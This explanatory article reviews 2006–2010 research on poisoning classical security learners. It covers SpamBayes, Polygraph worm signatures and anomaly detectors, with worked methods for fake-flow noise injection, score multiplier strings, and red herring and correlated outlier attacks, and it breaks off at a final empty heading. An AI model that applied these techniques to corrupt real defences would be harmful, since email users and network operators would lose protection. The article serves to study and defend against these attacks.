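# Early poisoning attacks on spam filters, worm signature generators and network anomaly detectors, 2006–2010

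## Security systems that learn from traffic an attacker can write

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts a learning system by supplying some of its training data, which can change how the system treats everyone else's data. Between about 2006 and 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere showed that poisoning worked against three kinds of security software: email spam filters, programs that write signatures for Internet worms, and detectors that raise an alarm when network traffic looks abnormal. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a flaw in their software, and a signature is a pattern of bytes that a network filter uses to recognise and block it. All three kinds of security software learned from live traffic, some of which outsiders could write.

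### Why defenders turned to learning

The first spam filters ran on hand-written rules. *A Plan for Spam* (2002) describes the roughly six months that the programmer Paul Graham spent writing such rules. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection but also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. Graham then wrote a program that counted how often each word appeared in spam and in his other mail. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, though these are his own figures for his own mailbox.

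Spammers also kept rewording spam to get round the filters. A rule that looks for a word fails once spammers misspell it, but a filter that retrains on recent mail learns the misspelling automatically. The misspelling is then better evidence of spam than the original word. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that an organisation would retrain its filter periodically, for example weekly, to keep up with changes in spam.

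The trouble with worms was their speed. On 19 July 2001 the Code-Red worm began probing random Internet addresses for a known flaw in Microsoft's web server. Moore, Shannon and colleagues report in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that it infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Network operators at the time wrote signatures by hand. They noticed odd behaviour, compared notes, studied recorded packets and published a byte pattern. Kim and Karp say in *Autograph* (2004) that this took hours or longer.

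Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated the effect of such a delay. In their simulation, even if every machine on the Internet could filter by signature, defenders would have about two hours to hold a worm like Code-Red to 1% of vulnerable machines, or about two minutes if the worm probed a hundred times as fast. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled in size every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. People could not respond that quickly, so researchers set out to build programs to write signatures.

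### What each system takes in and puts out

A spam filter learns from messages that someone has already sorted into spam and ham (legitimate email), then gives a verdict on each new message. Graham's version started from about 4,000 messages of each kind. It split them into tokens (words or other short strings) and computed for each token the probability that a message containing it was spam. For a new message, it picked the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lay farthest from 0.5 and combined them. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the combined probability is the product of the p's divided by the sum of that product and the product of the (1 − p)'s. Two tokens at 0.97 and 0.99 give 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. Graham treated anything above 90% as spam. SpamBayes combines its tokens by a different formula and has a third verdict, "unsure", between ham and spam.

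A worm signature generator reads the traffic crossing the edge of a network and produces signatures for a filter to apply. Kim and Karp's system, Autograph, first looks for outside machines that try and fail to connect to many internal addresses, since worms of the time found their victims by blind scanning. For the next 24 hours, it adds every successful connection from such a machine to a suspicious pool. The data of one connection, reassembled from its packets, is called a flow. Once the pool holds enough flows for one destination port (the number that identifies a service, such as 80 for the web), Autograph cuts them into blocks and counts how many flows contain each block. The most common blocks become signatures, because a spreading worm repeatedly sends much the same bytes.

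An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. It builds a model of normal traffic from measurements of ordinary traffic, such as the volume on each link of a network or the bytes in each request to a server, and raises an alarm when new traffic differs from the model by more than some threshold. This lets it catch attacks that nobody has seen before. However, any attack traffic present during training becomes part of the model unless someone notices and removes it.

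### The retraining loop

*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) describes the learning process in a way that applies to spam filters, worm signature generators and, with small changes, anomaly detectors.

1. *Traffic arrives.* Mail reaches an inbox, or a monitor records flows at the edge of a network. The outsider's data enters here. Sending it requires no password and no break-in.
2. *Something labels it.* For spam this is usually the user, who presses one button for junk and another for ordinary deletion. For worms it may be a scanning test like Autograph's, or a specially monitored server that detects an exploit as it happens. The labelled samples go into two pools, suspicious and innocuous. An outsider cannot write the label directly but can often bring it about: a machine that scans the network on purpose will get its next connections labelled as suspicious, whatever they contain.
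3. *The learner updates.* It goes through both pools and produces a new set of token scores, signatures or normal ranges. Newsome and colleagues assumed that it keeps its old samples and adds the new ones. If it started afresh each time, an attacker could prevent it from ever settling on a correct filter.
4. *The new filter goes into service.* It judges the traffic that arrives next, some of which comes from the same outsider, and the loop begins again.

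Step 2 needs one classifier to build another because the first is either impractical to run on everything or not accurate enough. A user can tell spam from ham but does not want to read all of it. A monitored server identifies exploits accurately but runs slowly, while a scanning test is easy to run but makes mistakes. The learner uses a limited number of these labels to build a classifier fast enough to apply to every message or flow.

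Careful labelling does not keep an attacker's messages out of a spam filter's training data. Nelson and colleagues considered how an organisation might choose its training mail. If it trains on everything, it trains on the attacker's messages. If people label the mail by hand, they correctly label the attacker's messages as spam, and the filter still trains on them. Even if it trains only on the filter's mistakes, an attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. In their experiments, the attacker controlled the message bodies but not the headers, and every attack message was labelled as spam in training. Newsome and colleagues called this situation learning from a "malicious teacher". They observed that most learning algorithms came from settings where the examples arise by chance or where a teacher picks them to be helpful.

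### Poisoning and evasion

Spammers had been fooling filters for years before anyone wrote about poisoning, mostly by evasion. In evasion, the attacker writes a message that the filter will misclassify, without changing the filter itself. For example, a spammer whose sales pitch keeps getting caught might replace the telltale words with less common synonyms until a version gets through.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of poisoning with the same aim. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends a harmless message built from the same words: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The filter's owner retrains the filter on this message as legitimate mail. A filter that records only which words are present cannot distinguish the two messages, so the pitch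 now scores as more legitimate than it would have. The spammer must ensure that the retraining happens before the campaign starts, and the attack works less well for words that are already strong signs of spam, such as "Viagra".

Poisoning changes the filter, so it can also affect how the filter handles other people's mail, whereas evasion only helps the attacker's own messages get through. A business could use poisoning to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer.

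### The two kinds of error

A false negative is a malicious message or connection that the system treats as legitimate, and a false positive is a legitimate one that it treats as malicious. An attacker may want to cause either, and the Berkeley researchers later used this distinction to classify attacks as attacks on "integrity" or "availability".

A false negative briefly annoys the user, who deletes the spam with a click, but a false positive can make them miss a job offer. Graham judged that for most users losing legitimate mail is ten times as bad as receiving spam, and he noticed that the danger grows as filters improve, because people stop checking the mail a good filter has caught. Nelson and colleagues counted legitimate mail marked "unsure" as nearly as harmful as legitimate mail marked spam, since the user must either search another folder or face the doubtful messages in the inbox,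 and a filter that marked everything unsure would save no time.

The balance is different on a network, where a false negative may be an infected server that goes on to infect others. A false positive blocks a legitimate connection, and because a filter applies each signature to all the traffic on a port, one bad signature can block thousands. If an anomaly detector only raises alarms, each false alarm takes up an operator's time, and operators who receive too many will start to ignore them or turn the detector off.

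### Random noise and chosen noise

Training data always contains errors, such as when users press the wrong button or scanning tests flag innocent machines. Designers expected these errors and had some reason from learning theory not to worry about them. In the late 1980s, Angluin and Laird's *Learning from Noisy Examples* studied learning when each example has a fixed chance of being mislabeled. For one important class of logical rules, the paper gave an efficient method that finds the right rule as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

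A filter can tolerate random errors because they fall on all examples alike. Suppose it trains on 1,000 messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 20 of them, all ham. If users mislabel 10% of messages at random, about 2 of those 20 end up as spam, so "invoice" still looks like a sign of legitimate mail, and more data makes the estimate more reliable. Suppose instead that an attacker writes 100 of the 1,000 messages and puts "invoice" into every one, and users correctly label them spam. The word then appears in 100 spams and 20 hams. The share of bad data is still 10%, but all of it affects the same word, and collecting more mail does not help if the attacker keeps sending a tenth of it.

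In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988; journal version 1993), Kearns and Li calculated how much corrupted training data any learner could withstand. They were thinking of sources such as faulty transmission equipment, whose errors follow no convenient pattern, and they modelled the worst case as an adversary. Each example has a fixed probability of coming from the adversary instead of the true source. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it produces a rule that misclassifies less than a fraction e of the positive examples and less than e of the negative ones. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this once the adversary's share of the examples reaches e/(1 + e). For an error below 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

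The proof builds two situations that call for different rules but produce the same training data. For email, the two situations could be the inboxes of a bank clerk and a concert promoter. A tenth of the clerk's legitimate mail concerns mortgages, and a tenth of the clerk's spam advertises concerts. For the promoter, the two topics are swapped. The rest of their mail is clearly either legitimate or spam.

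The clerk and the promoter each start with 1,000 genuine spams and 1,000 genuine hams. The adversary adds 100 mortgage messages to the clerk's spam pool and 100 concert messages to the clerk's ham pool, and does the reverse to the promoter's pools. The adversary has then written 100 of the 1,100 messages in each pool, or about 9%. Both spam pools now contain 900 obvious spams, 100 concert messages and 100 mortgage messages, and the two ham pools also match each other. A learner given these pools, or larger ones in the same proportions, cannot tell whose mail it is, so any rule it learns will misjudge at least a tenth of the ham or a tenth of the spam for one of the two users.

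The theorem concerns the worst case, so some filters may still work when an attacker writes 9% of their training data, because real mail may be easier to separate than the mail in the proof and real attackers know less. A smaller share can also break a filter. Kearns and Li showed that a learner can reach error e against a share below e/4 (2.5% in the example) if it finds a rule that disagrees with nearly as few of its training examples as possible. Finding such a rule may take impractically long. SpamBayes does not search for one, and Nelson and colleagues made it useless with 1% of the training messages.

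Learners that train on only one class of example are even weaker in this model. Kearns and Li considered rules that require several of n possible conditions to hold at once. If the allowed error is e, a learner that receives only positive examples cannot tolerate a malicious share of e/(n − 1) in its training data, which is about 0.1% for 100 conditions and an error of 10%. Some worm signatures are rules of this kind. They match a flow only if it contains every byte string on a list, which the generator compiles from the suspicious pool alone.

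## Fake worm traffic against the Polygraph signature generator

Autograph and the other early signature generators looked for one long byte string that every copy of a worm contained. A polymorphic worm has no such string, because it encrypts its code with a new key for each copy and varies the short routine that decrypts it. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) presented a generator that could produce signatures for such worms. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, May 2006) showed that a worm could often defeat Polygraph by sending a harmless fake along with each real copy of itself.

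Polymorphic worms were still a future threat. *Hamsa*, a paper by Li, Sanghi and colleagues on a rival generator from the same 2006 conference, reported no known examples on the Internet. All three teams therefore tested on worms they had made themselves.

### How Polygraph finds a worm's fixed bytes

A worm cannot vary every byte it sends, because it has to exploit a particular flaw in a server program. Its request must make the server run the faulty code, and usually must also overwrite an address in the server's memory with one of the few values that will give the worm control. The bytes that do this are the worm's invariants, and every working copy must contain them. Newsome and colleagues studied more than fifteen software flaws and found that exploiting nearly all of them required some invariant bytes.

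The main example was the Apache-Knacker exploit, an attack on the Apache web server. The attacker sends a web request with two "Host" lines. The server joins them in a space too small to hold both, and the excess overwrites the address that the program will jump to next. The strings that stay the same in every copy of the exploit are ordinary parts of a web request ("GET", "HTTP/1.1" and "Host:" twice) and two bytes of the new address (FF and BF in hexadecimal). None of these strings is a good signature by itself. The longest one, containing "HTTP/1.1", appeared in 92.5% of the legitimate flows in the test traffic, and even the two address bytes appeared in 0.008%. Polygraph therefore combines several strings.

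A flow classifier first sorts the traffic for each destination port into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. Newsome and colleagues left the choice of classifier open and assumed that it would make mistakes. They used the word "noise" for legitimate flows that end up in the suspicious pool. Polygraph then looks for tokens, which here are strings of at least two bytes that recur in the suspicious pool, and builds three types of signature from them:

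- A *conjunction signature* is a list of tokens. A flow matches if it contains all of them, in any order.
- A *token-subsequence signature* also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order.
- A *Bayes signature* gives each token a score. A flow matches if the scores of the tokens in it add up to more than a threshold.

When generated from at least three copies of the Apache-Knacker worm and no noise, all three signature types caught every worm in the tests. The conjunction signature wrongly matched 0.0024% of legitimate flows, the token-subsequence signature 0.0008% and the Bayes signature 0.008%. No type was best for every worm, so Newsome and colleagues advised generating all three and using whichever seemed to make the fewest errors.

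### How Polygraph copes with stray flows

A single legitimate flow in the suspicious pool could ruin a conjunction or token-subsequence signature, because these two types use only tokens that appear in every flow. Polygraph therefore divides the pool into clusters and writes a signature for each one. Each flow starts as its own cluster. For each pair of clusters, Polygraph computes the signature that merging them would produce and counts how many flows in the innocuous pool that signature matches. It merges the pair with the lowest count, because flows that share something rare probably come from the same worm. It repeats this until every possible merger would cause too many false positives or only one cluster remains. Clusters with fewer than three flows do not get a signature.

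This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best merger available at each step and never undoes one. Newsome and colleagues acknowledged that two flows from different worms might resemble each other by coincidence, and that merging them early could rule out the correct grouping. They accepted this risk because checking every possible grouping would take too long.

Bayes signatures need no clustering, because a flow can match without containing every token. A string becomes a token if it appears in a minimum share of the suspicious pool (20% in the noise tests).

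For these tests, Newsome and colleagues mixed five worm copies with up to 50 legitimate flows drawn at random from recorded traffic. The conjunction and token-subsequence signatures still caught every worm when 91% of the pool was noise. The Bayes signature caught every worm up to 80% noise and none beyond that. This limit comes from the 20% rule, because the worms' invariants no longer qualify as tokens once worms make up less than a fifth of the pool.

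Perdisci and colleagues took 80% as Polygraph's claimed resistance to noise, but the claim was about accidental noise. A random web request has little in common with a worm beyond the standard request format, so Polygraph has no basis for grouping the two together. Newsome and colleagues considered an attacker who plants flows in the innocuous pool, but they treated flows that did not belong in the suspicious pool as accidents.

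### Getting a fake flow into the suspicious pool

In the attack Perdisci and colleagues described, a worm sends one or more fake flows to each machine it tries to infect. A fake flow does not have to exploit anything, so it can leave out the invariants and contain almost anything else.

The attacker does not need to know which flow classifier the defenders use, because most classifiers of the time would treat the worm's real copy and the fake alike. A scanning test like Autograph's classifies a flow only by the machine that sent it. A honeypot, a machine set up to attract attacks, records whatever arrives. Some classifiers compare the mix of bytes in a flow with that of normal traffic, and a fake with the same mix as the worm will appear equally abnormal. To separate the two, a classifier would have to check whether a flow takes over a program.

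### Why each worm copy ends up with its own fake

Each fake flow shares some random strings with the worm copy that it accompanies and with no other copy. Perdisci and colleagues call these strings fake invariants. Suppose that the suspicious pool holds three worm copies and their three fakes. In its first round, Polygraph compares every possible pair:

| Pair | What the two flows share | Legitimate flows that match |
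|---|---|---|
| Two worm copies | Request format and true invariants | Very few (7 of 100,459 in the experiments) |
| A worm copy and its own fake | Request format and fake invariants | Almost certainly none |
| A worm copy and another copy's fake | Request format | Many |
| Two fakes | Request format | Many |

Polygraph merges the pair whose signature has the fewest false positives, so it puts the first worm copy with its own fake. The fake lacks the true invariants, so they disappear from the cluster's signature. If Polygraph added a second worm copy to this cluster, the three flows would share only the request format, and the signature would match far too much legitimate traffic. The second and third copies therefore also go with their own fakes. Merging any two of the resulting clusters would again leave only the request format, so Polygraph stops merging.

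None of the three signatures matches the next copy of the worm, because that copy carries different random strings. The clusters may also be too small for Polygraph to generate signatures from them, since Perdisci and colleagues kept the minimum cluster size of three flows, and a worm copy and one fake flow make only two.

The fake invariants look like better evidence than the real ones because the attacker can make them longer, while the flaw in the server fixes the length of the real ones. As a rough model, suppose that each byte in a signature has the same probability p of appearing in a legitimate flow, independently of the others. A signature with L bytes then matches a legitimate flow with probability p to the power L, so the longer signature always looks safer. If p were 0.1, a two-byte signature would match one legitimate flow in 100, while a ten-byte signature would match one in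 ten billion.

The attack can still fail by chance. Two worm copies may share another string besides the invariants. Such coincidences are common when a token can be as short as two bytes, since two unrelated strings of 900 random bytes have about a dozen two-byte matches on average. With the extra string, the signature for the two worm copies may match nothing in the innocuous pool either. Perdisci and colleagues assumed that Polygraph would break such a tie at random. If it merges the two worm copies, the true invariants survive.

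### Why legitimate requests outscore the worm

Fake invariants do little harm to a Bayes signature. Each one appears only in one worm copy and its fakes, which normally make up too little of the pool for it to become a token. A worm could send five fakes with every copy, which would push the true invariants below the 20% limit for tokens. Perdisci and colleagues found an attack that needs only one or two fakes per copy because it exploits how Polygraph scores tokens.

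The score of a token t is

score(t) = ln( share of suspicious flows containing t ÷ share of innocuous flows containing t )

where ln is the natural logarithm. A token that is common in the suspicious pool and rare in the innocuous pool gets a high score. In one experiment the suspicious pool held ten worm copies and twenty fakes. The two address bytes appeared in 10 of these 30 flows and in 7 of the 100,459 innocuous flows, so their score was ln(0.333 / 0.0000697), or 8.47. The string "HTTP/1.1" appeared in every suspicious flow but also in most innocuous ones, and it scored only 0.46. The other parts of the request format added almost nothing, and the worm's total came to about 8.9.

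To spoil the signature, the attacker picks a string that the worm does not contain and that appears in 5% to 20% of legitimate traffic. If half of the suspicious flows are fakes that contain this string, it becomes a token with a score between ln(0.5/0.2) and ln(0.5/0.05), or 0.9 to 2.3, which is far below the worm's total. But the attacker can instead fill the fakes with overlapping pieces of the string. Each piece becomes a token with its own score, usually a little lower than the whole string's. A legitimate request that contains the whole string contains every piece, so it collects all of their scores. Perdisci and colleagues call the pieces score multiplier strings.

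Polygraph is vulnerable to this attack because it adds the tokens' scores as if each token were separate evidence. Newsome and colleagues assumed that tokens appear in a flow independently of one another. This often holds approximately in practice, as they noted, but not for overlapping pieces of one string.

One string in the experiments, "shockwave-flash", appeared in 11.9% of the web requests that Perdisci and colleagues sampled. They printed part of the signature generated from the pool of 30 flows. It contains eleven overlapping pieces of "shockwave-flash", whose scores range from 0.8 to 1.7 and total 15.6. A legitimate request that contains "shockwave-flash" therefore scores at least 15.6, while the worm scores about 8.9.

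No threshold can work under these conditions. One low enough to catch the worm also blocks every legitimate request that contains the string, and raising it enough to let those requests through makes the filter miss every worm.

### What the experiments measured

Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They used the Apache-Knacker exploit and filled the variable parts of each worm copy with random bytes, as Newsome and colleagues had done. Their legitimate traffic was several days of web requests from a university network with thousands of machines, recorded in October and November 2004. They used 100,459 of these flows as the innocuous pool, another 217,164 to test for false positives, and 100 new worm copies to test for false negatives.

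The first experiments tested only the Bayes signature. With ten worm copies and ten fakes in the suspicious pool, a threshold of 9.5 caught every worm but also matched 11.74% of the innocuous pool. At any higher threshold, the signature missed every worm. The 11.74% is close to the share of requests that contained "shockwave-flash", so the signature probably matched nearly all of those requests and few others. The fakes also contained pieces of a second string, "Firefox/0.10.1", but the scores for its pieces in the printed part of the later signature add up to only about 6.8, too little to raise a request's score above the worm's.

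Newsome and colleagues had set Polygraph to accept at most 0.001% false positives from a Bayes signature. Under that limit, Polygraph would have raised the threshold until the signature missed every worm.

The second set of experiments tested all three types together, with five worm copies in each pool. A run counted as a success for the attacker if no conjunction or token-subsequence signature matched the worm and the Bayes signature could catch it only with more than 1% false positives. Perdisci and colleagues considered 1% intolerable for a filter that blocks traffic. They ran each test 45 times with one pair of score multiplier strings and 20 times with another pair. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded:

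| Signature type | First pair of strings, one fake per copy | First pair, two fakes | Second pair, one fake | Second pair, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three together | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues concluded that 50% noise could stop Polygraph from producing useful signatures "a majority of the times". At that level, which takes one fake per worm copy, the attack defeated all three signature types in 20 of 45 runs with the first pair of strings and 4 of 20 with the second, less than half in each case. The claim is true of conjunction and Bayes signatures taken separately, but a defender who followed the advice to generate all three types would usually have had at least one signature that worked. With two fakes per copy, or 67%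 noise, the attack succeeded in 28 of 45 runs and 17 of 20, so the claim holds at that level.

The figures support the weaker claim in the paper's abstract, that 50% noise prevents Polygraph from *reliably* generating useful signatures. Defenders could not depend on a system that fails in a fifth to almost half of outbreaks. Even 67% noise is well below the 80% that Polygraph had withstood when the noise was random.

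Using several types of signature helped. The three types failed together about as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. For example, with the first pair of strings and one fake per copy, independent failures would give 0.733 × 0.600 × 1, or 44%, almost exactly the measured rate. But the experiments covered only one exploit, and the difference between 44.4% and 20% shows that the result depends on which strings the attacker picks.

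Li and colleagues found the same weakness in the clustering in a different way, by constructing an example on paper in which 1% noise is enough to make Polygraph lose a worm's invariants. The worm has three invariants and three versions, each with four extra tokens of its own, and all of these tokens are equally rare in legitimate traffic. The suspicious pool contains 99 copies of each version and three stray flows, one for each version, containing that version's four extra tokens. Each version shares four tokens with its stray flow but only three with the other versions, so Polygraph merges it with the stray flow and loses the invariants.

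Li and colleagues also ran a test at 50% noise with a different web server exploit. They gave each worm copy different strings taken from the legitimate flows in the suspicious pool. In both trials, Polygraph's signature missed every worm. The test favored the attacker, who would not normally know which legitimate flows were in the pool. But Li and colleagues thank Newsome and Song for Polygraph's source code, so the weakness probably did not come from how Perdisci and colleagues had rebuilt the system.

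### Possible defences

Perdisci and colleagues suggested two ways to protect the Bayes signature but doubted both. The first was to discard suspicious flows that contain score multiplier strings. Defenders would not know which strings to look for, because a sample of 5,000 web requests yielded about 300 candidates, the attacker chooses how to split them, and a worm could switch to new ones as it spreads. Searching for every possible piece would take a lot of computation, and the filter might also discard real worm flows that happened to contain one.

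Perdisci and colleagues' second suggestion was to let each byte of a flow count towards only one token, so that the scores of overlapping pieces would not add up. The eleven printed pieces of "shockwave-flash" all overlap one another, so a request containing that string would score at most 1.7 from them instead of 15.6. They thought an attacker might get round the change by cutting several strings into pieces that do not overlap. But they expected this version of the attack to cause far fewer false positives, because a legitimate request would probably have to contain several of the strings at once to outscore the worm.

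Neither change would protect the other two types of signature, which fail because of the clustering. Hamsa avoids clustering and builds a signature one token at a time. At each step, it chooses the token that keeps the largest number of suspicious flows covered while staying under a limit on false positives. Li and colleagues proved an upper bound on the share of worm flows in the pool that such a signature can miss. At 20% noise, with typical settings, the bound is 8.75%. The proof assumes that the noise contains the same mix of tokens as normal traffic. Li and colleagues conceded that the fake flows of Perdisci and colleagues might break this assumption, and left building a classifier that could resist them as an open problem.

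Perdisci and colleagues thought the underlying problem was the flow classifier. They expected attackers to find other ways to mislead any generator that works only from byte patterns, as long as fakes could enter the suspicious pool. They argued, without testing it, that fakes would also spoil the signatures of Nemean, a generator that groups connections by their mix of bytes and type of request. They proposed combining several sensors, on individual machines and on the network, to detect what a flow actually does, but left this for future work.

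Taint analysis, an existing technique, could help separate fake worm flows from real ones. It follows data from the network through a running program and raises an alarm if that data takes control of the program. A fake flow exploits nothing, so it would never set off the alarm. Newsome and colleagues made this point in *Paragraph*, their September 2006 reply. Perdisci and colleagues had left such methods out of their study, arguing that these methods ran on individual machines and did not work against worms that attack the operating system itself.

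Newsome and colleagues thought accurate labels would not be enough. The rest of *Paragraph* describes attacks they named "red herring" and "correlated outlier", which work even when every flow in the suspicious pool is a real worm.

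## Correctly labelled but misleading worm samples

Newsome and colleagues, who designed Polygraph, wrote *Paragraph* independently of Perdisci and colleagues' work on the noise injection attack, at about the same time. Newsome and colleagues recommended a sound initial classifier, such as taint analysis, to keep fake flows out of the suspicious pool.

Newsome and colleagues then showed that Polygraph can fail even when every label is correct. They called an attacker who supplies correctly labelled but misleading samples "delusive". Only some of the bytes in a worm copy have to be invariant, so the attacker can fill the rest with strings that the exploit does not need. These strings can act as red herrings: the learner makes its signature require them, and later copies evade the signature by leaving them out. The attacker can also make worms resemble some legitimate traffic so closely that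 no signature separates the two.

### Red herrings at random

A Polygraph conjunction signature lists every token that all the collected worm copies share. In the randomized red herring attack, the worm's author picks α spurious tokens, and each worm copy includes each of them with probability p. By chance, some of these tokens appear in every copy Polygraph has collected, so they enter the signature. A later copy that lacks even one of them does not match the signature and evades detection.

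Newsome and colleagues derived the share of worms that the signature misses:

1. A given spurious token appears in all s collected copies with probability p^s. On average, αp^s spurious tokens therefore enter the signature.
2. A new copy contains all of these tokens with probability p^(αp^s).
3. The signature misses every other copy, so the false negative rate is F = 1 − p^(αp^s).

Suppose α is 400, p is 0.995 and the learner has collected 100 copies. Since 0.995^100 is about 0.606, about 242 spurious tokens remain in the signature. A new copy contains all 242 with probability 0.995^242, or about 0.30, so the signature misses about 70% of worms. (Using the average number of remaining tokens as the exponent is not strictly correct, but an exact calculation also gives 70%.) Each spurious token looks much like an invariant because it appears in nearly every copy, but the signature misses most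 worms because it requires so many of these tokens at once.

The attacker has to choose p with a number of samples in mind. For a given s, the value that lets the most worms through is e^(−1/s). The formula gives these false negative rates for 400 spurious tokens:

| Worm copies collected | p = 0.9 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
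| 500 | Under 0.1% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 14% |

When p is low, almost every worm gets through at first, but the learner soon discards the spurious tokens. Raising p reduces the number of worms that get through, but they continue to get through for much longer.

Newsome and colleagues implemented this attack with a real exploit for the ATPhttpd web server. The exploit needs 800 bytes of padding to overflow a buffer, and they turned the padding into 400 two-byte tokens, so the worm did not have to grow. For each pool size, they generated worm copies, ran Polygraph's conjunction learner on them and tested the resulting signature on 1,000 new copies. The measured rates agreed with the formula for both tested values of p, 0.9 and 0.995.

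Polygraph's clustering does not help. If it puts all the worm copies into one cluster, the signature is the same as without clustering. If it splits them, one signature might require the invariants and tokens A, B and C, while another requires the invariants and B, C and D. A single cluster would have required only the invariants, B and C, so the split signatures miss more worms.

### Red herrings dropped one at a time

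In the dropped red herring attack, every worm copy at first carries all α spurious tokens, so the signature requires all of them. The worm then leaves one out, and the signature misses every new copy until the learner collects a sample without that token and publishes a corrected signature. The worm then leaves out another. If the learner updates after every sample and the worm responds at once, the signature misses every worm until the learner has collected α samples, and none after that.

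This version is more effective but harder to carry out, because the worm has to find out when a new signature is in use. The worm can drop a token late with little harm to the attack, but dropping one too early wastes it. Slow updates also help the attacker, since the worm spreads freely for at least α times as long as one update takes. If an update took a minute, 400 tokens would last almost seven hours. Newsome and colleagues derived these results mathematically and measured only the randomized version.

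### How far the worm would spread

To estimate the effect of these delays, Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that probes Internet addresses at random. The model assumes one million vulnerable machines and a learner that monitors 1,000 of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses. Whenever the worm probes a monitored address, the learner correctly recognises it, updates the signature and instantly distributes it everywhere.

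On average, the worm makes about 4.3 million probes for each one that reaches a monitored address. Over that many probes, it has about a one in 1,000 chance of probing any particular vulnerable machine. If the current signature misses every worm, the worm therefore infects about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable machines before the learner receives each further sample it needs. The worm's speed doesn't change this percentage, because a faster worm also delivers samples to the learner faster.

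| Worm | Machines infected |
|---|---|
| Polymorphic, no red herrings | 4,990 (0.499%) |
| Randomized red herrings, p = 0.999 | 305,000 (30.5%) |
| Dropped red herrings | 330,000 (33.0%) |

The figure for the ordinary polymorphic worm assumes that Polygraph needs five samples to write a correct signature. The paper mistakenly gives 4,990 machines as 0.0499% of the million instead of 0.499%. Both attacks use 400 spurious tokens, and dropping the tokens one at a time multiplies the number of infections by about 66.

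Randomized red herrings are nearly as effective with p = 0.999, although the signature then never misses more than about a third of worms. A signature that misses a modest share of worms over thousands of samples does more harm here than one that misses every worm for a short time. By the same equations, the worm would infect about 23% of the machines with p = 0.995 and about 4% with p = 0.9.

These numbers come from a calculation, not from running worms on a network. The model favours the defenders by ignoring the time real updates take and the efforts a careful worm would make to avoid monitored addresses. But it also assumes that nobody patches or disconnects a server and that the defenders rely entirely on conjunction signatures. Newsome and colleagues concluded that conjunction signatures were unsuitable for a system meant to protect many sites at once.

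### Why red herrings fail against the Bayes signature

Polygraph sets the threshold for a Bayes signature using only the innocuous pool, so that no more than a small share of legitimate flows score above it. Spurious tokens that never appear in legitimate traffic therefore do not change the threshold. They raise the score of any worm copy that contains them, but a copy without them still scores above the threshold on its invariants alone.

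To keep false positives low, a designer might instead set the threshold as high as possible while still catching every worm in the suspicious pool. Spurious tokens in the collected copies would then push the threshold up, and a new copy with one token fewer would fall below it and go undetected.

### The correlated outlier attack

To defeat a Bayes signature, an attacker can add tokens from legitimate traffic to the worm. The attacker looks for a type of request that makes up a small share of traffic and contains several distinctive tokens. Each worm copy includes only some of these tokens, chosen at random, while each legitimate request of that type contains all of them.

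Suppose that 5% of legitimate requests contain all ten of a set of tokens, the rest contain none, and each worm copy contains three. Each token then appears in about 30% of the suspicious pool and scores ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.8. A legitimate request with all ten scores 17.9. A copy of the Apache-Knacker worm would get 5.4 from its three tokens and about 10 from its invariants (a little more than in the earlier example, because no fakes dilute the pool). Its total of about 15.4 is lower than the legitimate request's score.

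The general condition is that the spurious tokens a worm copy leaves out must be worth at least as much as its invariants. If each copy contains a fraction β of the α spurious tokens, q is the share of innocuous flows containing any given one of them, and w is the share that the learner expects to contain all the invariants, the attack works when

(1 − β)α × ln(β/q) ≥ ln(1/w)

and β is greater than q, since otherwise the learner would not treat the tokens as signs of a worm. In the example, the seven missing tokens are worth 12.5 and the invariants about 10.

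Any threshold either blocks the legitimate requests of that type or misses every worm. Polygraph would miss the worms, since its limit on false positives is far below 5%. Collecting more samples does not help, because new copies of the worm have the same mix of tokens. A correlated outlier attack can go on indefinitely, whereas a red herring attack ends once the worm has no spurious tokens left to exploit.

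The attacker cannot see the innocuous pool and has to guess how common the tokens are, but the guess need not be precise. For Apache-Knacker with β at 30%, ten tokens work as long as each appears in less than about 7% of legitimate requests. With five tokens the limit falls to about 1.7%, and with 100 it rises to 26%, though an attacker would struggle to find so many that always occur together. Newsome and colleagues also evaluated this attack by calculating from the condition, and did not test it on recorded traffic in their paper.

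The attack works because Polygraph counts related tokens as separate evidence. Perdisci and colleagues had exploited the same weakness with overlapping string pieces, but this attack needs no fake flows. Newsome and colleagues thought it would also work against spam filters. A spammer could add words that tend to appear together in job offers, and a filter trained on that spam might block a real offer.

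### Adding harmless traffic to the training pools

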